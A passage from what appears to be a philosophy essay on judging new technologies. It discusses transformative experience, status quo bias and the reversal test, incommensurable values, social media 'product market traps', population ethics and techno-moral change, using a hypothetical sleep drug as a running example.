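A trial like COACH should be fairly informative for adults who lost their hearing late in life, since most of them probably want to follow conversations both before and after treatment. An infant barely has a standard of satisfaction that an implant could meet or change, and will form one while growing up. If most adults who grew up with implants were glad they did, and most who grew up signing were too, parents who knew this would still have to choose.

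### Using probabilities and other people's testimony

Pettigrew (2017), in *Transformative experience and the knowledge norms for action*, gives a reply that several philosophers share. Someone who doesn't know whether an adoption agency will accept her can assign a probability to each possibility, and she can do the same for how good being a parent would be for her. In his simplified example, 10% of parents value parenthood at 10, 60% value it at 3 and 30% value it at −12. If she has no reason to think she is unusual, and is sure that the agency will accept her, the expected value of applying is:

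(0.1 × 10) + (0.6 × 3) + (0.3 × −12) = 1 + 1.8 − 3.6 = −0.8

If she values remaining childless at 0, she should not apply, even though 70% of parents in the example assign a positive value to being parents. She can work this out without knowing what parenthood is like, because the calculation only requires numbers for how good it might be.

In *Expecting the Unexpected* (2015), Tom Dougherty, Sophie Horowitz and Paulina Sliwa make a similar point with a mystery box. Everyone who looks inside has a good experience, and although nobody can describe it, it would be reasonable to look. The example is a serious problem for the third step of Paul's argument, because it shows that people can have good evidence of an experience's value without knowing what it is like. They add that new experiences often resemble familiar ones closely enough that we partly know what they will be like.

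Paul doubts that people can use statistics about others to judge how good such an outcome would be for them. The evidence on whether children make parents happier is mixed, and researchers cannot yet say which individuals will benefit. In a hypothetical example from the philosopher Sarah Moss, half of all women who give birth call the experience miraculous, but only 10% of those who decline an epidural do. A woman who might decline one does not know that her own chance of calling it miraculous is 50%.

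Paul also thinks that such a choice would be inauthentic. Someone who had always wanted a child but stayed childless because of a survey would be ignoring her own point of view. Pettigrew has a good answer to this, which is that she would be using other people's opinions to find out about herself. If she learned that the respondents had drastically different values from hers in every other part of life, she would stop relying on the survey. She would have no reason to stop if she were simply following the majority. Authenticity also matters less in public decisions, because an official deciding whether to license the sleep drug is choosing for millions of people and has good reason to use averages.

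Pettigrew's method allows a rational choice, but it turns part of the evaluation into another forecast. In the earlier calculation for the sleep drug, outcome A was worth +10. Suppose the government now thinks a life of sleepless leisure is equally likely to be worth +30 or −10. The average is still 10, so the expected value of allowing the drug is still +1. If the chance of +30 falls from 0.5 to 0.4, the average falls to 6, and the expected value becomes (0.4 × 6) − 3 = −0.6. A modest mistake about what the life would be worth to people is therefore enough to change the decision.

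Someone considering parenthood can ask parents what it is like, but there is no one to ask about a technology that nobody has used. Forecasters would have to compare it with familiar experiences, which may resemble it only slightly. Where testimony exists, it comes from people whom the experience may have changed, so it helps more with the epistemic problem than with the personal one. Pettigrew handles the personal problem separately by weighting a person's earlier and later values, but leaves open what the weights should be.

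### Whether the problem is new

People often have to choose without knowing how good an outcome would be, as when they order an unfamiliar dish or move to a new city. Bykvist and Stefánsson (2017), in *Epistemic Transformation and Rational Choice*, are among those who doubt that transformative experiences are as extraordinary for decision theory as Paul suggests. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy traces parts of her account to earlier work, including Lewis's work on what experience teaches and Edna Ullmann-Margalit's argument that big decisions fall outside rational choice because they tend to change the person who makes them.

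Steele and Stefánsson (2021) accept more of Paul's account. They think someone facing a transformative experience may not know what the possible outcomes are, as with the discovery of X-rays. Pettigrew can answer that she doesn't need to describe the outcomes, because each one's value is some number, and she can assign probabilities to the possible numbers. That is formally correct, but if she has no idea what might happen, she has little basis for choosing those probabilities.

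### Values that do not depend on what it is like

Some critics, including Reuter and Messerli in *Transformative decisions* (2018), reject Paul's premise that what an experience is like plays the central part in choosing whether to have it. Paul herself notes that people once had children because they needed an heir or more hands on the farm. The philosopher Rachel McKinnon gives the example of a person considering a gender transition who is severely depressed and at risk of suicide. That person can rationally choose to transition without knowing what life afterwards will be like, because the alternative is so bad.

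Parents considering an implant can likewise ask whether their child will be safe, learn a language early and be able to talk to the rest of the family, and they can care about these things without knowing how an implant sounds. In *Paul's Reconfiguration of Decision-problems in the Light of Transformative Experiences*, Bykvist (2019) finds an important grain of truth in Paul's approach for a narrow set of cases, such as trying a new taste in a safe setting when no important objective values are at stake, but few decisions about technology are like that.

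This reply limits Paul's argument but does not refute it. She points out that an experience could be so good or bad that it outweighs everything else, and the person choosing cannot rule this out in advance. Villiger (2024), in *Transformative Experience*, adds that the other values can also be inaccessible to someone who has not yet undergone a personal change. A hearing parent who cannot see why anyone would care about Deaf culture doesn't know what it is like to be deaf, and may also be missing a reason that only becomes clear to people who live in that culture.

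### Which technologies the argument covers

People who buy a cheaper battery will drive further or charge their phones less often, and they already know what both are like, so they can judge it without a new kind of experience. The argument might apply to new ways of living that cheap batteries eventually made possible, but most buyers can ignore it. It also applies to almost none of what Swierstra calls hard impacts. For example, governments could decide that CFCs were harmful without knowing what skin cancer feels like.

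The argument is strongest for technologies that give people a new sense or take one away. Paul's critics suggest that people can use experiences like babysitting or raising a cat to imagine parenthood, but someone who has never heard anything has no similar experience to draw on. Drugs or brain implants that produced wholly unfamiliar moods or ways of thinking would raise the same problem. The sleep drug is an intermediate case, because most adults have stayed up all night but nobody has felt rested after ten years without sleep.

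Gradual changes are harder to classify. *Effective altruism and transformative experience* (2021) counts growing from ten years old to thirty as a transformative experience, alongside sudden ones such as gaining a sensory ability. Smartphones may have changed people gradually. Someone in 1995 could have imagined a phone that took photographs and showed maps, but she might not have been able to imagine feeling uneasy whenever she left home without it. As phones developed, she could have asked people who had owned the latest one a little longer, but by then they would have changed a little too.

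## Weighing gains and losses once they are known

Even with a full description of an outcome, an accurate idea of what living in it is like, and values that will not change, someone judging it has to weigh what people would gain against what they would lose. In *The Reversal Test*, Bostrom and Ord (2006) discuss technology that would make people more intelligent. They think we are deeply uncertain about both what its consequences would be and how to evaluate them. Someone who knew all the consequences, they write, might still find it difficult to tell whether they were good on balance.

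### Preferring things as they are

One reason for the difficulty is status quo bias, which Bostrom and Ord define as an inappropriate preference for an option because it keeps things as they are. They cite a study of two groups of electricity customers in California, one with much more reliable service than the other. Researchers offered both groups the same six combinations of reliability and price. In the group with more reliable service, 60.2% chose to keep it and 5.7% chose the other group's cheaper, less reliable service. In the other group, 58.3% chose to keep their less reliable service and 5.8% chose the more reliable one. If people had been judging only what reliability was worth to them, the two groups should have given more similar answers.

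Philosophers have looked for the same bias in reactions to an imaginary technology. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), Robert Nozick described an experience machine that could give people any experiences they liked. They would float in a tank, with electrodes attached to their brains, and believe that they were writing a great novel or making a friend. Nozick expected most people to refuse to plug in for life. He used this as an argument against hedonism, the view that only pleasure and pain determine how well a person's life goes. In *Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!*, Weijers (2013) put Nozick's case to 79 students, and 66 (84%) preferred reality.

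In 2010 the philosopher Felipe De Brigard reported an experiment that reversed the starting point. He asked 72 American undergraduates to imagine learning that they had spent their whole lives in such a machine, and that they could now leave it or go back to the life they knew. He told one group nothing about their real lives, and 54% chose to leave. Of those told they were really prisoners in a maximum-security prison, 13% chose to leave, and of those told they were really millionaires in Monaco, 50% did. De Brigard concluded that people are reluctant to abandon the life they have been living, whether or not it is real. *Reality Doesn't Matter* (De Brigard, 2025) defends the same conclusion and adds that risk aversion may also play a part.

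The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine* gives 13% as the share of people who choose reality when they imagine already being in the machine, but this is easy to misread because it doesn't mention the prison. The other two groups are a fairer comparison with Weijers's 84%, and they suggest a drop of about 30 points. That figure is rough because De Brigard did not test Nozick's original case on his own students and had only about 24 people in each group.

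Some of the reluctance may also be reasonable. *Experience machine experiments*, a report on a later survey, describes Basil Smith's argument that people who leave the machine lose everyone they know. Wanting to keep one's friends is not a bias, even if the friends turn out to be simulated. Nozick's case differs because he doesn't make clear whether someone who plugs in would still experience those relationships.

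Weijers tried to remove status quo bias by having students choose for a stranger called Boris. Boris has unknowingly spent half his life in the machine and half in reality, so neither option is his status quo, and nearly all his most enjoyable experiences happened in the machine. About 55% of 82 students said he should choose the machine. In an earlier test with slightly different wording, about 60% chose it for Boris, compared with 48% when he was simply a stranger who had been offered a place in one. The 12-point difference was of borderline statistical significance, but it suggests that the bias is real and smaller than De Brigard's results imply.

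Rowland (2017), in *Our Intuitions about the Experience Machine*, points out that Boris would be much happier in the machine. Students could therefore think that reality matters and still choose the machine for him because pleasure matters more. Rowland changed the story so that both lives would be equally happy, and 73 of 81 participants then chose reality. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy considers it a severe flaw that participants had no option to say the two lives were equally good. But Rowland asked them to explain their choices, and only one of the 73 wrote that it made no difference.

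Rowland's explanation also fits De Brigard's results, since far more people chose to stay in the machine when the alternative was prison than when it was Monaco. Most people seem to value both pleasure and contact with reality. Their judgments are much less stable when they have to decide how much of one to give up for the other, and evaluating a technology usually requires such a decision.

### The reversal tests

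Bostrom and Ord propose two tests for status quo bias. The simpler one, the reversal test, applies when people object to changing some quantity, such as intelligence or lifespan, in one direction. They should then consider changing it in the opposite direction. If they think that would be bad too, they must believe that the present level is better than anything slightly above or below it. That would be a coincidence, because a quantity that can take many values usually has only a few that are better than those around them. They therefore need to explain why the present level is one of them.

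Bostrom and Ord briefly note that the tests can also apply to sleep. Suppose someone thinks it would be bad if people needed seven hours a night instead of eight. If she thinks needing nine would also be bad, she has to explain why eight is best. In 2003 the US President's Council on Bioethics came close to addressing the same question about lifespan in its report *Beyond Therapy*. The Council worried that much longer lives might be worth less, and wondered whether people should then want to undo the gains of the past century. It said that it did not want shorter lives and denied that the present lifespan was ideal, but it did not pursue the question.

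A person can pass the test by giving a good reason, and Bostrom and Ord consider several. Evolution may already have produced the best level, as it probably has for the size of the heart relative to the body. This is less convincing for sleep, because our ancestors could do little at night without electric light, and because evolution favours having descendants over having a good life. The disruption of changing may also outweigh the benefit. Making everyone four inches taller would mean replacing clothes and doorways for no obvious gain. A country that adopted the sleep drug would have to rewrite its rules on working hours and noise, but only once, and the extra hours would be permanent. A third possible reason is the risk of an unexpected disaster, but there is no such risk if the outcome is known.

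The double reversal test takes such reasons into account by imagining a different history. Bostrom and Ord's example is a poison that damages people's intelligence, but it works the same way for sleep:

1. A chemical in the water makes everyone need nine hours of sleep instead of eight. A treatment would permanently reduce the need by an hour. Should people take it, to stay at eight?
2. Years later the chemical is about to disappear. If people do nothing, they will need only seven hours. Should they do something to keep the need at eight, such as putting more of the chemical in the water?
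3. Anyone who answers yes and then no has accepted a world in which people need seven hours. She therefore has a strong initial reason to favour the treatment today, when there is no chemical in the water.

The test is ingenious because staying at eight hours requires action in both steps, so a person who merely dislikes change can't rely on that feeling for both answers. But the second answer may depend too much on the example, because most people would refuse to put a harmful chemical in the water whatever they thought about sleep. If they could return to eight hours by skipping a harmless pill, those who feared that employers would take the extra hour might well skip it. They might also prefer to keep the hour and limit the working day. Bostrom and Ord recognise that real decisions involve more than two options, and suggest testing the options in pairs.

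The sleep drug would also eliminate sleep entirely. Bostrom and Ord accept that their test is less decisive for large changes, since a wide range is more likely than a narrow one to contain a peak. Someone could agree that seven hours of sleep is better than eight and still think that five is better than none. The test also needs a quantity that can go up or down, and many technologies don't involve one. It isn't clear, for example, what the opposite of inventing social media would be. Bostrom and Ord note that inequality is a problem for the test too. If a person of average welfare becomes either better or worse off, society becomes less equal, so in this respect the status quo is a peak.

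G. A. Cohen raised a deeper objection to treating this preference as a bias. In *Rescuing Conservatism* (2011), he argued that people have reason to keep a valuable thing because it is that particular thing, even if they could replace it with something slightly more valuable. A college might reasonably refuse to swap its old customs for somewhat better ones. On this view, someone who would regret the end of sleep, dreams and bedtime may be responding to a real loss. Cohen didn't think that such losses always outweigh the gains, so she would still have to judge how much they count. She may learn from the reversal tests that she is giving the present too much weight, but she can't use them to work out the right amount.

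### Privacy against safety

Even an unbiased person may be unable to rank two outcomes. Suppose a city knows exactly what a network of face-recognition cameras would do. It would prevent 20 murders a year, and it would let the police look up where anyone had been on any day. A resident who cares about both safety and privacy thinks hard about the city with the cameras and the city without them, and can't call either better.

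Even if the resident can't choose between the camera network and having no cameras, the two may not be equally good. The philosopher Ruth Chang discusses one reason to doubt that they are, the small-improvement argument, in her introduction to *Incommensurability, Incomparability, and Practical Reason* (1997). Joseph Raz and others had already used the argument. A network that prevented 21 murders and was otherwise the same would clearly be slightly better than the original. If the original were exactly as good as having no cameras, the improved network would have to be better than having no cameras, just as one more gram tips a balanced scale. But the resident may be as undecided as before. If she is right to be undecided, then the original network is neither better than having no cameras, nor worse, nor equally good.

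This is a problem for the sum that decision theory uses, which gives each outcome a single number, V(o). Two numbers are either equal or one is larger. If the small-improvement argument works, no single number represents the value of the cameras. We could use a range instead. If having no cameras is worth 0 and the network is worth anything from −3 to +5, one more life saved might move the range to between −2.9 and +5.1. That range still includes 0, so the improvement doesn't settle whether the network is better than having no cameras.

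Some philosophers think that one option is better and the resident doesn't know which. This is hard to rule out, but she already knows all the facts about both cities, so it is unclear what else she would need to learn. On John Broome's account, "better" is vague, like "bald", and the cameras are a borderline case. Others think that privacy and safety can't be compared.

Chang argues that a technology's gains and losses can be compared. A network that prevented every murder in a violent country might clearly be better than no network, and one that prevented no crime would clearly be worse. We could move from the first to the second by removing one prevented murder at a time. She finds it implausible that such a small difference could make two comparable options incomparable. She concludes that options in the middle are comparable but "on a par", a fourth relation besides better, worse and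 equal. Critics reply that if "better" is vague, we should distrust arguments built from many tiny steps.

These explanations have different practical consequences. If one option is better, a city that chooses the other makes a mistake. If they are on a par, two cities can choose differently and both be right, and Chang thinks people can then make one option right for them by committing to it. But a city could install the improved cameras, remove them, and later install the original ones. If both versions are on a par with having no cameras, each step is permissible by itself, but the city ends up with a system that is clearly worse than the one it first installed. To avoid this, it has to remember its earlier choices.

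### Leaving alone or leaving together

When many people use a technology, its value to each of them can depend on what the others do. In *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps* (2024), Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues measured this for TikTok and Instagram in experiments with more than 1,000 American college students.

The researchers first asked users to choose between keeping their account and deactivating it for four weeks in return for money. They changed the sum until they had narrowed each person's price to a range of $20. Users then named a price for deactivating if all the other participating students at their university were asked to do the same. Finally, each user imagined deciding for everyone, with a choice between keeping things as they were and having all participants deactivate, including themselves. The researchers worked out whether each user would need to be paid to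 choose deactivation or would pay to make it happen. Some of the choices could have real consequences, which gave participants a reason to answer honestly.

| Average for each platform | TikTok | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| Payment users wanted for leaving alone | $55 | $47 |
| Payment users wanted for leaving when others were asked to leave too | $39 | $37 |
| Amount users would pay for everyone to leave, themselves included | $24 | $6 |
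| Share of users who would pay for everyone to leave | 60% | 46% |
| Amount non-users would pay for the users to leave | $65 | $39 |

The average TikTok user therefore wanted $55 to give up the app alone and would have paid $24 for everyone to give it up. The two answers are consistent, because she was comparing having TikTok with two different alternatives. Bursztyn and colleagues express the relationship like this:

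value of having an account = value of the platform existing − value of being a non-user while others use it

If having an account is worth $55 to users and the existence of TikTok is worth −$24, then being without an account while others use the app is worth −$79. People stay on the app to avoid that loss, and economists who look only at the $55 will think that TikTok benefits its users. The researchers call this a "product market trap". Among users who would prefer a world without the platform, 76% on Instagram and 40% on TikTok gave the fear of missing out as a reason for using it.

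To check whether students simply disliked technology companies, the researchers repeated the experiment with navigation apps. Users would have needed to be paid to accept everyone giving those up, so the negative values for social media are not just a product of the method. But there are other reasons for caution. Only 57% of TikTok users and 46% of Instagram users agreed to take part, and those who refused probably valued the apps more. The mass deactivation was supposed to happen only if the researchers recruited two thirds of the students at a university, which they never did. On average, Instagram participants thought the deactivation had a 45% chance of happening.

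The Instagram result is also close to an even split. The average user would have paid $6 for everyone to leave, but the median user would have wanted $10 to accept this. And 57% of Instagram users said they would prefer a world without their platform, compared with 33% of TikTok users. This reverses the order of the two platforms in the table. Users may have had good reasons for answering differently, because the payment question covered four weeks at one university and the other covered the whole world forever. Still, these results do not establish a single value for either platform.

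A student deciding whether to delete her account should use the first comparison, since her friends will stay. A government deciding whether to restrict the platform needs the comparison in which everyone leaves. It also has to weigh the users who would pay to have everyone leave against the 40% of TikTok users and 54% of Instagram users who would not. Averaging the dollar amounts treats a dollar as equally important to everybody, although $24 matters more to a poor student than to a rich one.

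The sleep drug could easily become a trap of this kind. If an office worker's colleagues take it and work through the night, she may pay a lot for it to keep her job, even while wishing that nobody had it. Its sales would then reflect how badly people wanted to avoid being the only ones without it.

### Technologies that change who is born

All these comparisons involve people who exist whichever outcome occurs. Over a longer period, technologies also affect which people are born. Derek Parfit asked in *Reasons and Persons* (1984) how many of us would have been born if nobody had invented railways and motor cars. Our parents might never have met, or might have conceived a different child, as in Greaves's example of the old lady crossing the road. Most Americans who told Pew that the car was a change for the better would not have been born without it, so they had no alternative life to compare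 with their own.

This leads to what Parfit called the non-identity problem. Suppose factories that make the sleep drug leak a chemical that will make life harder in 200 years. Without the drug, ten people would then live at a welfare level of 80. With it, ten people would live at 60, and their lives would still be well worth living. Couples who no longer sleep also conceive at different times, so the ten people at 60 would not be the same people as the ten at 80. The ten at 60 would have no reason to wish that their ancestors had banned the drug, because they would then never have existed.

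Parfit proposed that if the same number of people would live in either outcome, it is worse if those who live are worse off than those who would have lived. He rejected the common view that an outcome can be worse only if it is worse for somebody, which implies that the leak does not make the future worse. Most philosophers accept something like Parfit's proposal, though David Boonin has defended the conclusion that causing the worse-off people to exist does not wrong anyone. Bostrom and Ord point out, against views like Boonin's, that nearly everyone would object to deliberately selecting embryos with severe genetic disorders.

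Parfit's principle applies only when the same number of people would live in either outcome. A technology for growing cheap food might let a much larger population live on the same land, with less for each person. To compare populations of different sizes, we could add up everyone's welfare. Ten people with a welfare of 100 each have a total of 1,000, while 2,000 people with a welfare of 1 each have a total of 2,000. If the higher total is better, then a huge population whose lives are barely worth living is better than a small group of people with wonderful lives. Parfit called this the repugnant conclusion.

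Judging by the average avoids it, since 100 is far more than 1. But averaging also gives strange results. Suppose ten people live at 100, and a technology would add either one person who suffers at −10 or ten people with good lives at 50. Adding the sufferer gives an average of 990 ÷ 11 = 90, while adding the ten good lives gives 1,500 ÷ 20 = 75. By this standard, it would be better to create one person whose life is not worth living than ten people who are glad to be alive.

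Parfit also showed that the repugnant conclusion is hard to escape without relying on totals. His argument compares three populations:

| Population | People | Average |
|---|---|---|
| A | 10 at 100 | 100 |
| A+ | 10 at 100 and 10 at 40 | 70 |
| B | 20 at 75 | 75 |

A+ seems no worse than A, because it only adds ten people with lives worth living and harms nobody. B seems better than A+, because it is more equal and has a higher total and a higher average. So B seems no worse than A. If we repeat these steps with ever larger populations, we end up with the crowd whose lives are barely worth living.

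The philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius has proved a series of theorems showing that the problem is not limited to totals and averages. One of them uses five conditions, which are roughly as follows:

1. Of two equally large populations, one is better if everyone in it is equally well off and better off than anybody in the other.
2. It is no worse if one person loses slightly so that enough others have excellent lives instead of barely worthwhile ones.
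3. It is no worse if one well-off person loses slightly so that enough worse-off people rise to her new level.
4. Adding enough miserable lives is never better than adding lives worth living.
5. Adding enough excellent lives is at least as good as adding many terrible lives along with any number of barely worthwhile ones.

Each condition seems hard to deny, but Arrhenius proved that no consistent ranking of populations by welfare can satisfy all five. There may still be a correct ranking, but it must violate at least one of the conditions. The proof does not establish which one, and philosophers disagree about which to reject. In *What Should We Agree on about the Repugnant Conclusion?* (2021), a large group of philosophers and economists argued that a theory can be acceptable even if it implies the repugnant conclusion. More facts about the future would not settle this dispute, since everyone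 already knows exactly how many people are in each population and how well they live.

### When the verdict is clear anyway

None of these problems matters much when one outcome is better on every count. Suppose a new anaesthetic is cheaper and safer than the old one and hurts nobody when others use it. Choosing it doesn't require trading one value against another, so the two options are not on a par. Patients would welcome it whether they were choosing for themselves or for everyone. Its users may have children they would not otherwise have had, but if the population stays the same size and people are better off, the outcome is better by Parfit's principle. Even if the population grows a little, total and average wellbeing can both rise. The radio gave people large benefits with little loss, which may partly explain why almost everyone Pew asked approved of it.

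An outcome can be clearly good overall without being better in every respect. If the city's cameras prevented 2,000 murders a year, reasonable values for them might range from +50 to +90, and any value in that range would make them good overall. Similarly, governments disagreed about how much an intact ozone layer was worth, but once the cost of replacing CFCs had fallen, most of the values they might have given it led to the same decision.

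The verdict depends on how these problems are resolved when a reasonable change in the weights would reverse it, or when different populations or comparisons give opposite answers. For the sleep drug, a favorable verdict on outcome A, in which people spend their nights on leisure, is fairly safe. A person who now sleeps eight hours would have 50% more waking hours, and would want to give them up only if she missed dreaming very much. In outcome B, people spend their nights working. Each worker might pay to keep taking the drug, but also pay to have everyone stop. If the extra output also supported a population twice as large, with somewhat worse lives, B could count as an improvement by total welfare but would count as a loss by average welfare.

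## How technologies change the values used to judge them

A technology can help change how people weigh its gains against its losses. A country might value rest highly when it licenses the sleep drug. Thirty years later, most of its citizens might regard rest as wasted time, partly because they grew up among people who never slept. Philosophers call this techno-moral change. The term covers changes in what people believe is good or right and in how they act on those beliefs, whether or not what is really good changes too.

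### How new devices unsettle moral habits

Most morality is habit. Swierstra (2013), in *Nanotechnology and Technomoral Change*, remarks that something is already wrong with a person who needs careful thought to decide against killing an annoying colleague. He calls such settled norms "cold" morality. When a technology makes a norm easy to evade or hard to apply, people start arguing about it, and cold morality becomes "hot" ethics. They may adopt a new norm that also becomes habit, return to the old one, or never agree. Swierstra developed this account with Dirk Stemerding and Marianne Boenink, and took the idea of morality as habit from the American pragmatist philosopher John Dewey.

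Some devices weaken a norm by removing the penalty for breaking it. Swierstra's example is a capsule of artificial blood that lets a bride appear to be a virgin on her wedding night. One religious authority complained that it encourages illicit sex. But the capsule also helps the demand for virgin brides survive, because fewer families find out that a bride is not a virgin. The contraceptive pill similarly removed a penalty that had deterred women from sex outside marriage, but it could also take away a wife's reason for refusing her husband.

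Other technologies create obligations by making something possible. A woman who can't swim has no duty to dive in after a drowning man, but she may have one once she learns. Similarly, once doctors could test a foetus for hereditary disease, they had to justify not testing. Swierstra describes a Dutch case in which the parents of a severely disabled girl sued a hospital because the gynaecologist had thought a test unnecessary, despite the family's history of hereditary disease.

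### The moral version of Collingridge's dilemma

Collingridge's dilemma is that people can easily control a technology only before they know its effects. Kudina and Verbeek (2019), in *Ethics from Within*, argue that a technology that also affects values creates a further problem. Early on, nobody knows how it will change the values people will use to judge it. Later, people can see its effects but may judge them by values the technology helped to form.

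This could make a large difference to the case for allowing the sleep drug. Suppose that in outcome B, where work expands to fill the night, people lose 3 units of rest and gain 4 units of output. A government that gives rest a weight of 3 and output a weight of 1 will value B at (3 × −3) + (1 × 4) = −5, as in the original calculation. A generation raised on the drug might give rest a weight of 1 and output a weight of 2, and so value B at (1 × −3) + (2 × 4) = +5. If the value of outcome A stays at +10, the expected value of allowing the drug rises from +1 to (0.4 × 10) + (0.6 × 5) = +7, even though the probabilities of A and B have not changed. A later government that used the new weights could not treat its approval of the drug as independent evidence that the earlier government was wrong about B, because the drug helped produce those weights.

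Kudina and Verbeek studied how people began to rethink privacy in online discussions of Google Glass, glasses with a camera and a small display that Google introduced in 2013. The company promised wearers control over their own data, which fits the familiar idea of privacy as control over information. That did little for people near a wearer, who couldn't tell whether the glasses were filming them and objected to meeting the device on dates and in cinemas and locker rooms. In the discussions, people also took privacy to include being able to shape one's own identity and "civil inattention", the courtesy by which strangers in public places leave each other alone. Kudina and Verbeek present this method as a modest way to anticipate value change, because researchers can observe how people start to talk about a new device instead of imagining society decades later.

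The study is good evidence that people found one definition of privacy inadequate, but weaker evidence that their values changed. People who comment online are not a representative sample, and nobody had asked these people before Glass what privacy meant to them. They may have been expressing an old concern. In 1890, two years after the first Kodak camera went on sale, the American lawyers Samuel Warren and Louis Brandeis complained about "instantaneous photographs" and defended a right to be let alone.

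Google stopped selling Glass to consumers in 2015, so it had little time to change anyone's values permanently. Later camera glasses may provide a better test. *Exploring social perceptions of everyday smartglass use in Australia* reports that the Ray-Ban Stories, which Meta released in Australia in 2021, reached more of the major eyewear shops than any earlier smart glasses and caught the attention of the privacy regulator. EssilorLuxottica, which makes Ray-Ban glasses, said in February 2025 that it had sold two million pairs of the successor model since late 2023. Those sales show that many people are willing to wear a camera. Researchers would have to ask bystanders the same questions over several years to find out whether they mind the cameras less than they did in 2013.

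*An absurdist ethics of AI* also applies the moral dilemma to artificial intelligence. It argues against judging AI systems purely by existing moral conventions, because the systems may change those conventions.

### How a tool can change a moral belief

Philosophers of technology distinguish six main ways that technologies change the values used to judge them, two of which work through people's decisions. A technology can add options, as embryo testing did for prospective parents. Before the test existed, the birth of a child with a severe hereditary disease was bad luck, but now parents who decline it may have to defend their choice. A technology can also make an action easier or harder. Insulting a stranger anonymously online takes much less nerve than doing it face to face, which makes a norm of politeness harder to maintain.

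Technology can also change values through relationships, in three ways. It can create new relationships, so that a gay teenager in a conservative village can find friends elsewhere, and everyone has to work out what they owe to people they have never met. It can change what people expect of each other in existing relationships. Washing machines saved labour, but some historians argue that families then expected cleaner clothes, so women did more washing. Technology can also shift power. The sociologist Stephen Barley found that American car dealers used to lie and invent reasons to buy at once, but bargained more honestly when customers could compare prices online and end a negotiation by hanging up.

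Sixth, a technology can change how people perceive a situation. Ultrasound let parents see a foetus as a separate being, and as a patient whom doctors might treat. Its effects varied. People who already thought abortion was wrong could take the image as confirmation, while others could use the scan to decide whether to continue a pregnancy.

A single technology can work in several of these ways, and its effects can spread to norms that seem unrelated. The economist Marina Adshade argues that contraception helped make sex outside marriage acceptable, and that some unmarried couples then had sex without contraception or with contraception that failed. As more unmarried women had children, the stigma of doing so faded too. This effect of contraception would have been hard to predict.

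Not all of these examples involve a change in values. Swierstra recalls that offering guests a cigarette was once good manners and would now shock them. But hosts in 1950 presumably cared about their guests' health too, and would have put the cigarettes away if they had known that smoking causes cancer. A rough test is to imagine explaining the new facts to people who lived before the technology. If they would agree with the later verdict, people have applied an old value to new facts. If they would understand the facts and still reject the verdict, the values have probably changed.

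### When existing values don't settle the matter

*Understanding Technology-Induced Value Change* (Van de Poel and Kudina, 2022) uses Dewey's philosophy to explain when values change. It treats values as tools for judging situations. People bring these values from earlier experience and partly share them. A technology may create what Dewey called an indeterminate situation, in which people feel that something is wrong but can't yet say what. They test their existing values on the situation, as a scientist tests a hypothesis. If those values don't resolve it, people have a reason to revise them or find others.

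Van de Poel and Kudina illustrate this with two siblings, Jane and Bob, who have four slices of bread between them. Jane believes in sharing fairly, which she would normally take to mean two slices each. But she is much hungrier than Bob, so she decides that a fair share this time is three slices for her and one for him. If the new interpretation applies only to this lunch, they call it value dynamism. If many people find in many situations that fairness should depend on need, the general meaning of fairness may change, which they call value adaptation. In a society with no idea of fairness, repeated quarrels over food might lead people to invent one, which would be value emergence. They add that a value can also keep its meaning but become more or less important, as health and safety seem to have become more important for a while early in the COVID-19 pandemic.

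Van de Poel and Kudina count Google Glass mainly as value dynamism, unless the new ideas about privacy spread to other technologies. Their example of adaptation is the "right to be forgotten". Search engines kept old mistakes visible indefinitely, and a teacher could lose her job over an old photograph showing alcohol. In 2014 the European Union's highest court ruled that people could ask Google to remove certain results about them. But a 1974 British law already allowed people to leave some criminal convictions behind after a period of rehabilitation. Van de Poel and Kudina accept that one could classify the case in any of the three ways.

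Sustainability, their example of emergence, is just as hard to date. It became a prominent global value after a United Nations commission reported on sustainable development in 1987, but the term goes back to a 1713 German discussion of forestry. If scholars can't agree in hindsight whether a value is new, forecasters will have even more trouble. The theory also has a practical weakness, because often no one can be sure that the old version of a value had failed until people have changed it.

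### The pregnancy test, the pill and brain death

In *Moral Uncertainty in Technomoral Change*, Nickel, Kudina and van de Poel (2022) studied three medical technologies to learn why some changes in moral habits cause so much distress and argument while others cause little. They drew on letters, interviews, people's recollections and earlier historical research.

Home pregnancy tests reached American women in the late 1970s. Until then, women had needed a doctor to confirm a pregnancy. Most of the women whose recollections survive in the archives took the test alone and decided what to do before telling anyone. Many doctors were hostile at first. One practitioner wrote to a public health journal in 1976 to ask for legislation limiting "such potentially dangerous kits". Buying a test could also harm a woman's reputation because advice books and magazines associated it with promiscuity. Many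 women travelled to another town to get one.

Much of the response to home pregnancy tests applied old values to a new product. Women had long wanted to know early and in private whether they were pregnant. Doctors' main stated objection was that users would get the procedure wrong, which was a factual question and a reasonable worry about the complicated early kits. But who had the authority to say that a woman was pregnant did change, and so did people's opinion of women who wanted to find out for themselves. Nickel and colleagues report that people gradually came to admire buyers for taking charge of their own bodies, but they credit much of this to the movement for women's reproductive rights. The test may have contributed to the change without causing it.

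The contraceptive pill, which American regulators approved in 1960, raised different questions for different people. Unmarried students were unsure what to think about casual sex. Some doctors doubted whether prescribing the pill for social reasons counted as medicine. Many Catholics softened their opposition during the 1960s, while more senior figures in the Church did not. Black women had reason to distrust birth control programmes after a long history of white control over their sexuality, but they also had to resist black nationalist leaders who wanted them to have more children. Nickel and colleagues call this uneven effect "differential disruption".

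For married couples who already approved of planning their families, the pill was a better way to do it. Attitudes to sex outside marriage are harder to classify. A moralist from 1950 who learned that the pill worked might stop objecting that such sex produces unwanted children, but she would still object that it is unchaste. People were applying an old value to new facts when they gave up the first objection, but their values changed if they stopped caring about chastity. Both probably happened, but we can't tell from the historical record how much of each there was.

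The third case began in the early 1950s, when mechanical ventilators allowed doctors to keep a patient's heart beating after the brain had shut down. Nobody knew how to classify such patients. In 1957 anaesthetists asked Pope Pius XII for guidance, and he replied that defining death precisely was up to doctors. Two American newspapers drew opposite conclusions from his statement. Meanwhile, surgeons were learning to transplant organs, which they could take only from donors who were clearly dead. At a symposium in 1966, experts couldn't agree whether to redefine death, and some warned against doing so just to make transplants easier. Two years later a committee at Harvard Medical School proposed criteria for death that doctors soon widely accepted.

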